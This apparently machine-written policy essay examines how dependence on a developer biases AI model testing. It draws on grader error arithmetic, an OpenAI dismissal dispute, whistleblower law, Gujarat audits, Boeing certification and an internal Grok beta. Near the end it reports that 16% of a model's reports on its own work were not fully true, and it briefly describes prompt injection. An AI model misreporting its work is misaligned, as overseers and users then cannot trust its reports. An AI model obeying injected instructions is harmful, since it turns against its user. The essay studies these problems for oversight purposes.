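Suppose a model correctly solves 80 of 100 tasks, and an automatic grader misjudges 10% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. It rejects 8 of the 80 correct solutions and accepts 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so the model scores 74. The team then re-examines all the failures and corrects the 8 mistakes, which raises the score to 82. Each correction was right, but the score is now two points too high because nobody re-examined the passes. Grok 4.6's published gain over Grok 4.5 on CursorBench was only 3.2 points, so an error of this size could matter in a launch chart.

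The team can prevent this error by deciding before the test which results it will re-examine, and by including a random sample of passes. Its hopes then have less influence on the score. The team can do this without an outsider, although an outsider can check that it did.

### When a delay pays

A small decision model helps to separate bias from a conflict of interests. Suppose a tester suspects a flaw shortly before launch, and the flaw is real with probability *p*. Postponing the launch to investigate and repair it costs the group *D*. If the group launches anyway and the flaw is real, the harm is *h* to the group and *H* to everyone, including the group. The expected harm to the group from launching is *ph*, so a group that considers only its own interests delays when

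p > D/h

If the cost of delay is the same for the public, the public would want a delay when

p > D/H

With D = 10, h = 50 and H = 500, the thresholds are 20% and 2%. When the probability lies between them, the group launches without misjudging anything, although the public would prefer it to wait. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios affect the result.

The model favors caution in one respect, because it assumes that the public loses no more from a delay than the group does. The public may lose more, since users have to wait for a useful product. If the public's loss is 30 instead of 10, its threshold rises to 6%, still well below the group's 20%. It stays below the group's threshold unless the public's loss from delay is at least ten times the group's, which is the ratio of H to h.

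Self-serving judgement lowers the tester's estimate of *p*. If the evidence supports 25% but a hopeful tester estimates 15%, the group launches even though a delay would serve its own interests. The group therefore has a selfish reason to correct biased judgement, but no such reason to close the gap between 20% and 2%.

Integration changes both D and h. When affiliates are waiting for a model, a delay holds up their work as well as the developer's sales, so D rises. If the model writes faulty code, affiliates that have adopted it suffer the consequences, so h rises too. But if the model helps a stranger to commit fraud, affiliates are hardly affected, and h stays about the same. Suppose that waiting affiliates raise D from 10 to 15, and that faulty code would do an additional 100 of harm inside the group:

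| Situation | D | h | H | Group delays above | Public wants delay above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer without affiliates, either flaw | 10 | 50 | 500 | 20% | 2% |
| Integrated group, faulty code | 15 | 150 | 600 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Integrated group, harm to outsiders | 15 | 50 | 500 | 30% | 3% |

If the suspected chance of a flaw is 15%, a developer without affiliates launches whether the flaw is faulty code or one that harms outsiders. The integrated group stops for the faulty code but launches with the flaw that harms outsiders. Integration has made it more careful about flaws that hurt its own companies and less careful about other flaws.

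The improvement for faulty code isn't guaranteed. The group's threshold falls only if h grows by a larger factor than D. If the affiliates were so impatient that D rose to 40, the threshold for faulty code would be 27%, higher than for the developer alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a tester who owns shares. If one unit is $1 million and an engineer owns a ten-thousandth of the group, a delay costs the engineer $1,000 and a real flaw $5,000. The engineer's threshold is therefore 20%, the same as the group's, and a larger holding doesn't change it. Shares give employees the same financial incentive as the group to address flaws, which is better than no incentive but doesn't account for outsiders' losses.

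If a report leads to a delay that also costs the engineer $500 in lost goodwill or a smaller bonus, the threshold for reporting rises to 1,500/5,000, or 30%. A $2,500 reward for each confirmed flaw would bring it back to 20%. Lowering it to the public's 2% would take a $70,000 reward, and at that threshold about 49 in 50 reports would be false alarms. Few managers would tolerate that for long, even if it were worthwhile for the public.

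### What changes when the tester works for an affiliate

A Tesla engineer who tries out Grok reports to a Tesla manager, whose targets concern cars. If the model writes bad code, the engineer risks little by complaining and may save the whole team time. The engineer also uses the beta on real tasks, where a wrong answer is hard to explain away because the program doesn't run. An affiliate's engineers may well be franker about such flaws than the developer's own testers. SpaceX staff showed this frankness in the spring, when some kept using rival tools.

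Beta testers at an affiliate have less influence over what happens after they report a problem than a developer's risk team does. The risk team may have the authority to delay a release, but a beta tester normally sends in a bug report and goes back to work. The report then reaches the people who control the release schedule, as the warnings at OpenAI did.

They also have little reason to look for harm to outsiders. In the decision model, the tester already suspects a problem and must decide what to do about it. An engineer who uses Grok to write factory software has no need to find out whether it would help a stranger plan an attack, and so has no suspicion to report. This gap would exist even if every engineer were honest and had nothing to fear.

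Having a separate manager protects testers less when Musk leads both companies. He is unlikely to mind a complaint about a slow tool, and may welcome it. He is more likely to mind a report that could stop a launch he has publicly promoted, and an engineer at Tesla is still under his authority. Cursor, by contrast, had its own management until August, and that management disclosed the codebase snapshot even while the sale to SpaceX was pending. The pressures on an affiliate's testers therefore depend on who employs them, what they find and how far up the report has to go.

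### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The best recent evidence of what happens to employees who dissent comes from OpenAI, which is outside Musk's group. On 1 October 2026 it confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the last two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

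OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published specifics.

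Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that they had leaked model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks, since police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

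The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that he checked in with his managers throughout, understood that senior staff supported the work, and took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They add that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape during the work.

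Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their jobs, but they disagree about whether the two broke the rules in doing so and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. The public can't settle either question without OpenAI's evidence. An employer may have good reasons to keep such evidence private, but Constantin reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives have pressed the company to state what the three shared, with whom, and why it was a cause for dismissal.

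What colleagues believe happened may matter as much to other testers as what did happen. If OpenAI's account is correct, staff who handle information carefully have nothing to fear, but they need to know which conduct broke the rules. The researchers write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The researchers have a stake in the dispute, and no survey supports their impression, but it is plausible because a sudden dismissal without public reasons makes any contact with outsiders look riskier.

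Other evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerates a good deal of dissent. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development of frontier AI, and the researchers do not claim in it that anyone lost a job for signing. OpenAI also says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors inside the company. But outside evaluators most need employees who will pass technical details to an investigator, and doing that alone is riskier than signing a petition with hundreds of others.

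### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. It is of limited use to AI testers because releasing a model with a dangerous flaw may not break any law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the signatories of the 2024 open letter made this complaint and also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. Developers of the most powerful models may not retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. But the protection is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The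 final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Act also limits the report's recipients to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern straight to an evaluator could not rely on this provision.

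Retaliation is difficult to prove under any law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and a court might struggle too. The California law helps somewhat. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee without the report.

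These rules largely do not cover engineers at a developer's affiliates. A risk specialist at SpaceXAI could qualify for whistleblower protection under the California law, but an engineer at Tesla who tries out Grok as a coding tool works for a different company and has no responsibility for catastrophic risk. The law counts affiliates' revenue in deciding whether a developer is large enough for its stricter duties, but it does not extend whistleblower protection to affiliates' staff.

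The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It already covered Tesla's staff, and it has covered SpaceX's since that company went public in June 2026. The Act might protect a tester who reported a belief that the group was deceiving investors about Grok's results. It would not protect a tester who thought the model was dangerous but that the company had described it accurately.

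European law covers more kinds of people. The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, though the report must still concern a breach. In the United States, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress in August to widen the proposals then before it. A month later Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

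Legal protection also tends to come late. A court can award a tester money or reinstate them, but it can't repair their relationship with their manager, and by then the model will usually have been on sale for months. Anonymous reporting avoids some of these problems, and California requires large developers to provide an internal channel for it. Anonymous reporting works less well in a small beta, where the developer's logs may show which engineer typed the prompt that exposed the flaw.

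## What other industries show when testers depend on those they test

Nobody has run a controlled experiment comparing AI evaluators that differ only in their independence. The decision model in the previous section explains why a group might launch a flawed product, but not how often dependent testers report false results. The best data on that come from other industries, especially from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

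### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a certified audit firm. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

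Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) for a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

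With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants in two industrial regions into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the ordinary system. For the other 233, four things changed over the two years of the trial:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
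- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two:

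Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air)/2

An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero, and one who reported too little pollution scored below zero.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the control group without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the back-checks found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

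The pattern held across all the pollutants:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If the back-checks were right, at least 34% of the passes auditors recorded under the ordinary system were false, compared with at least 8% under the reformed one. Some false reporting continued after the reform, when 39% of auditors' particulate matter readings in the reformed group still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

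The result doesn't depend on better auditors having joined the reformed group. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The systems differed in who chose the firm, who paid it and whether anyone checked its work. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed group.

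The trial is better evidence about deliberate misreporting than about the unconscious bias that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe in accountants. Auditors who charge less than it costs to take the measurements, and whose readings cluster just below the limit, are probably inventing some of those readings. An AI developer's staff who re-examine only the failures in a test are doing something much milder.

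About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Average concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The drop in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

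The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they were the most likely to be penalized. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where a penalty was likely.

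### Which parts of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The accuracy pay began a year after the rest, so its effect can be partly separated. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the new pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay itself helped, provided that nothing else changed for those auditors at the same time.

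The evidence that back-checks improved accuracy is weaker. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one control plant became more accurate at others, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Extra income alone can't explain the improvement, because a firm working in both groups had the money whichever plant it was reporting on.

The Gujarat trial did not separate the effects of random assignment from those of central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose, and back-checks are less effective if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors new clients. Anyone who cites the trial to support assigning AI evaluators centrally should therefore propose back-checks too.

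### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms, whereas employees of the aircraft maker Boeing did much of the certification work on its 737 MAX. This makes the 737 MAX a closer parallel to an AI developer whose group tests its own model. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

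The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long delegated some of this work to industry engineers. Under an earlier arrangement, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, including some who were company employees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. After 2009, Boeing appointed and managed its own unit, where it paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who acted for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a count of 24 FAA engineers in the office that oversaw them.

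Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, engineers expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought that check was gone. This is one person's account, but it suggests that it matters who appoints company testers and whom they can call, as well as who pays them.

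In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told committee staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which representatives had important information and did not pass it to the FAA:

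- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Several representatives later knew about this test.
- In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. An internal email warned that calling it new might mean more certification work and training. Boeing's lawyers reply that the team agreed to keep using the name MCAS.
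- In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues found no real violation of requirements, and Boeing made minor adjustments.
- In 2017, a representative knew that an alert for disagreement between two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, which Boeing continued to deliver.

The 2016 case is the most instructive for AI. An employee asked about the behaviour that later contributed to both crashes, so the company had the competence and access to spot the problem. Colleagues compared the question with the written requirements and took it no further, and it stayed inside the company. Auditors in Gujarat apparently invented readings, but Boeing's representatives did not in these four cases, so a back-check of their measurements might have found nothing wrong.

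The committee acknowledges that not all four cases broke the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that Boeing's delegated unit was not set up to ensure its staff were adequately independent. Boeing could evidently follow the procedure and still keep the regulator poorly informed.

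This is limited evidence for a general conclusion, because the investigators began with two crashes, looked for what had gone wrong, and had no comparison group. The four cases also don't show how many concerns Boeing's representatives did pass on. DOT OIG notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and the agency was delegating work for much of that time, so delegation can work, at least for long periods.

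The outside regulator, the FAA, also failed. It was a separate organisation with legal powers, but in practice it was not always independent of Boeing. According to the House investigation, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff responded to an agency survey, but 49% of those who did believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

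Boeing later reorganised its delegated unit to protect the representatives. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law reviewed the result in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. After more than 250 interviews, the panel concluded in 2024 that opportunities for interference and retaliation had decreased, but that Boeing could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking it uses to decide whom to lay off first. Some representatives had formally been assigned new supervisors but still reported to their old ones.

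Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to act for the FAA, which could refuse to certify an aircraft. Engineers at SpaceX and Tesla who tried out Grok had no comparable duty to an outside body, which makes them more likely to stay silent about a serious flaw. But Tesla's engineers don't earn their living by selling Grok, whereas Boeing's representatives depended on aircraft sales, and this makes silence less likely in the AI case.

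### Drug trials and credit ratings

A sponsor can obtain favourable results without anyone falsifying or hiding a measurement. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

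Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The difference may come from choices made before or after the trial, such as which rival drug to compare against, at what dose, and which results to publish. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

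AI developers make similar choices. SpaceX, for example, compared the cost of Grok 4.7 with that of expensive versions of rival models. Every figure in such a comparison can be accurate, so an auditor who only reruns the tests will find nothing wrong. The drug evidence suggests asking who chose the comparison as well as who ran it.

Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. General optimism at one agency is unlikely to explain this, because it would not depend on the business at stake. However, the companies were not randomly assigned, so the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat.

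A study by Griffin and Tang (2011) is more directly relevant to in-house testers. It compares two teams at one rating agency that judged the same securities, which were backed by bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. This is some evidence that separating testers from sales helps even inside one company.

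### How well the comparison carries over to AI

The Gujarat back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same thing in the same way. Suppose a repeat test differs from the original by

d = b + m + e

where *b* is the first tester's bias, *m* the effect of any difference in method and *e* random error. Averaging many repeat tests shrinks *e*. In Gujarat, both teams used the same technology and standard procedures, so *m* was close to zero and the remaining difference was mostly bias.

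In AI, *m* can be large. For example, the ranking of Composer 2.5 and its rivals changed when the harness changed, and repeating the tests more times would not settle which ranking is correct. A developer whose score looks inflated can reply that the critic used the wrong settings, and may be right.

Because there is no agreed correct reading, dependent testers have more room to make favourable choices and less risk of being proved wrong, which strengthens the worry about them. There is also less reason to expect that back-checks and accuracy pay would work as well as they did in Gujarat. The problem is smallest for a fixed benchmark with a published harness, where *m* can be brought close to zero, and worst for red teaming, since nobody has a list of all the flaws a team should have found.

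AI products also change much faster than factories. In Gujarat, the median back-check in the reformed group came ten days after the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. At the recent pace of Grok releases, a trial as long as the one in Gujarat would span nearly twenty versions. This faster pace mainly weakens the inference from other industries, because a slow cycle of audits, checks and penalties may not suit AI products. It also adds to the worry about independence, because an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to please the developer every few weeks.

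A software developer can keep an exact copy of the version it tested and let someone else test it months later, which isn't possible with wastewater. But the developer decides whether anyone outside gets that copy.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it had room for. Few outsiders can examine the most advanced AI models, and Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. The shortage leaves more of the testing to insiders, which adds to the concern about their independence. The FAA similarly delegated more work to Boeing than its small staff could closely oversee.

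A small profession could make testers more accurate. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more to lose from a bad reputation, so they have a better reason to be accurate even when the audited firm pays them. They add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

The kind of dependence also differs. Gujarat's auditors and the rating agencies needed their clients' fees, while an affiliate's engineers don't gain new clients by praising Grok. The evidence about fees therefore applies better to outside evaluators paid by a developer. The pressures at Boeing are more relevant to an affiliate's engineers.

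## What a first deployment inside the group can and cannot show

On 28 June 2026, Musk announced on X the private beta of Grok 4.5 at SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote, "Early evals show performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", meaning Anthropic's Opus models (quoted in Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reports that SpaceX then widened access after "positive feedback in beta testing". The public release came on 8 July, so the beta lasted ten days if it began when Musk announced it.

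### What is known about the beta

Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* (2026) reports that Tesla had already been testing beta versions of Grok for months, and that xAI product lead Andrew Milich had worked with its staff to fix problems. Some of that testing was probably on older models. Grok 4.5 was also still changing during the trial. Its base model had finished training in late May, but Musk wrote in the June announcement that reinforcement learning was continuing to improve it. The results in SpaceXAI's model card, by contrast, are for the final version unless otherwise noted.

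SpaceXAI has not published how many engineers took part, what they used the model for, which faults they found or what result would have delayed the release. Musk did not say which evaluations he meant by "early evals". Since he cited them on the day he announced the beta, they were probably the developer's own tests rather than results from the trial.

In the introduction to the model card, SpaceXAI promises to include ways in which "we and other organizations have found the model most useful", but the card doesn't mention the beta, and neither does Cursor's launch post. Almost the only public account of the engineers' verdict comes from Musk, the chief executive they work for. Two days after the release, he said they found his company's model "genuinely useful", according to Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

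SpaceXAI has not publicly described the beta as a safety evaluation, and no public information shows whether it included safety testing. The company ran separate safety tests for the model card, but the card is vague about which results would have blocked a release. SpaceXAI treats one honesty test as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", and calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. A risk framework xAI published in August 2025 was more specific in places. For instance, it required a model's rate of lying on an honesty benchmark called MASK to be below 50%. SpaceXAI has not said whether any such limit applied before the model went to SpaceX and Tesla.

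### What real work tests well

A trial of this kind can still be very informative because engineers bring half-finished code, undocumented internal tools and instructions that make sense only to a colleague. They also keep working with the result, so they may discover a week later that a change broke something else. A benchmark that stops when an automatic check passes would miss this.

Many faults in real work come from the connections between a model and other software. The model may call an internal tool incorrectly, time out on a very large codebase or lack permission to open a file. Such faults are tedious to find in a laboratory, which first has to reproduce the customer's systems. Part of Milich's work with Tesla staff was presumably finding faults of this kind.

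Real work also reveals cost better than a price list does. Suppose each attempt at a task costs *c* for the model and *r* for the engineer's time to check the result, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the engineer retries until an attempt succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

(c + r)/p

A cheap model might cost $0.20 per attempt and succeed 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1.50 and succeeds 75% of the time. If checking each attempt costs $2, a finished task costs $3.67 with the cheap model and $4.67 with the expensive one. If checking costs $10, the expensive model becomes the better buy, at $15.33 per finished task against $17.00. The two break even when checking costs $5. Only people doing the work can supply realistic values for *r* and *p*, which differ between companies.

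The tools that engineers choose for themselves are also evidence. Tesla's internal platform, Bottle Rocket, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*. Musk urged staff to try Grok and Cursor's Composer, but many preferred Claude. This is fairly strong evidence, because they could compare the models on the same work and chose Claude despite their chief executive's urging.

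Later usage figures would be much harder to interpret. From 6 July, Tesla limited each employee's AI spending to $200 a week unless someone approved more, but beta versions of xAI products didn't count towards the limit. Software engineers had often been using thousands of dollars' worth of AI. Electrek reports that on 10 July Musk told Tesla staff in a memo to switch to Grok "when possible", citing its lower cost. He also conceded on X that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better".

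An engineer who had been spending $1,000 a week on Claude would have to get approval, do less with AI or move $800 worth of work elsewhere. Grok's use at Tesla could therefore rise steeply without anyone coming to like it more. The limit took effect only two days before the public release, so it can't have distorted much of the beta, although The Information (2026) reports that Tesla had told employees about it in June. Controlling costs was a sensible aim for a company with bills of that size, but because the limit exempts one supplier's products, usage no longer measures which products employees prefer.

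Musk's memo also asked engineers to email him directly with feedback. A complaint sent this way could bypass several layers of management and reach someone able to act on it, but it would have the engineer's name on it.

### The rule of three

If the beta had gone perfectly, it would still have given only an upper limit on the rate of any particular kind of failure, such as deleting a file the model should have kept. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after *n* sessions without such a failure is about 3/*n*, and the same is true of an outsider's repeated tests. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.047%.

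A limit of 0.03% sounds reassuring, but across a million public sessions a day it still allows up to 300 failures daily. It also depends on the sessions being independent, on testers noticing every failure and on the model staying the same. A workplace trial rarely meets all three conditions:

| Trial with no reported failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent sessions, every failure noticed | 0.03% |
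| The same, but testers notice one failure in five | 0.15% |
| The same as the first, but only the last 2,000 sessions used the final version | 0.15% |
| 200 engineers with 50 similar sessions each (correlation 0.1) | About 0.18% |

The last row applies a standard correction for repeated sessions by the same engineer. Fifty similar sessions by one engineer carry less information than fifty by different engineers, so the correction divides the 10,000 sessions by 1 + 49 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,700 independent sessions. All the inputs are illustrative because SpaceXAI has not published any figures for the beta.

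Unnoticed failures are a realistic concern with coding agents. In SpaceXAI's own test of whether models report their work truthfully, 16% of Grok 4.5's reports were not fully true, and the rival models tested did worse. An engineer who believes a false report will count the session as a success.

A larger problem is that the limit holds only for sessions like those in the trial. Suppose 99% of public sessions resemble the beta and 1% are of a kind that no tester tried. In the worst case the model fails in all of that 1%, so the limit on its overall failure rate is

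0.99 × 0.03% + 1% ≈ 1.03%

Running ten times as many beta sessions would lower this only to 1.003%, while a few hundred tests of the missing kind would lower it far more.

### What engineers at work are unlikely to try

The beta's clearest omission is misuse, since engineers have no reason to look for it in their own work and would be unwise to try it on a work account. The beta could run for years without showing how the model responds to requests for help with a crime.

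Attackers can also target a model through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page, document or piece of code, hoping the model will obey them instead of its user. A company's own files are mostly written by its employees, so an agent that works on them encounters few of these attacks. The same agent may encounter many more once customers let it read email and browse the web.

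A deployment inside the group also leaves out vulnerable users. Employees are adults with jobs, and their colleagues may notice if something goes wrong. A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours at night about things nobody would raise in a work session, and harm can build up over many conversations that each look harmless.

Language coverage is harder to judge because SpaceXAI has not described the participants. Tesla has staff in Germany and China, but engineers probably wrote most of their requests in English or in code. Safeguards can work less well in languages with less training data. For the model card, SpaceXAI tested whether the model refused harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. These tests help considerably, but they leave out Hindi, Portuguese and many other languages.

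The group's engineers may also see nothing wrong with behaviour that would alarm a customer. Grok Build, the coding tool that uploaded users' entire repositories until 13 July, is a possible example. A SpaceX engineer might not mind sending code to another part of SpaceX, but a bank would object strongly. An outside tester brought the uploads to public attention, and SpaceXAI has not said whether anyone in the beta had noticed them.

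How much these omissions matter depends on who gets the model next. Grok 4.5 was released first to users of coding tools, office software and the developer interface, and SpaceXAI planned to add it to its consumer apps and X later. The beta was reasonable preparation for the first release, but it offers very little evidence about users of the consumer apps and X, who include teenagers, people in distress and people who enjoy provoking chatbots.

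### When the testers' work becomes training data

On 11 August 2026, SpaceX posted a recording of a staff meeting at which Musk described a plan to train Grok on the "sum total" of the company's information. He told employees, "So in a way, it will be trained on you," according to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reports that he also urged staff across departments to test internal Grok tools and give feedback. SpaceX has not said which messages, logs or documents it will use.

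Musk announced the plan a month after Grok 4.5's release, so it can't explain that model's reception in the beta. But it does affect what later trials can show, because the same people would supply the training data, say what needs fixing and then provide the positive feedback that supports a wider release.

The first effect is distribution fit, as with Cursor's data. A model trained on SpaceX's work should become better at that work, so the engineers' praise would be sincere and accurate but a poor guide for a hospital or a small accounting firm. SpaceX could measure the effect by keeping some departments' work out of the training data. If the model improved by 15 points on the contributing departments' tasks and by 5 on similarly difficult tasks from the other departments, about 10 points would come from familiarity.

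Feedback from volunteers can also improve even if the model doesn't. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers like a model and 40 dislike it. If half of the dissatisfied engineers go back to another tool, 60 of the remaining 80 users like the model, and satisfaction rises from 60% to 75%. A developer can avoid this misleading increase by continuing to survey everyone who started using the model.

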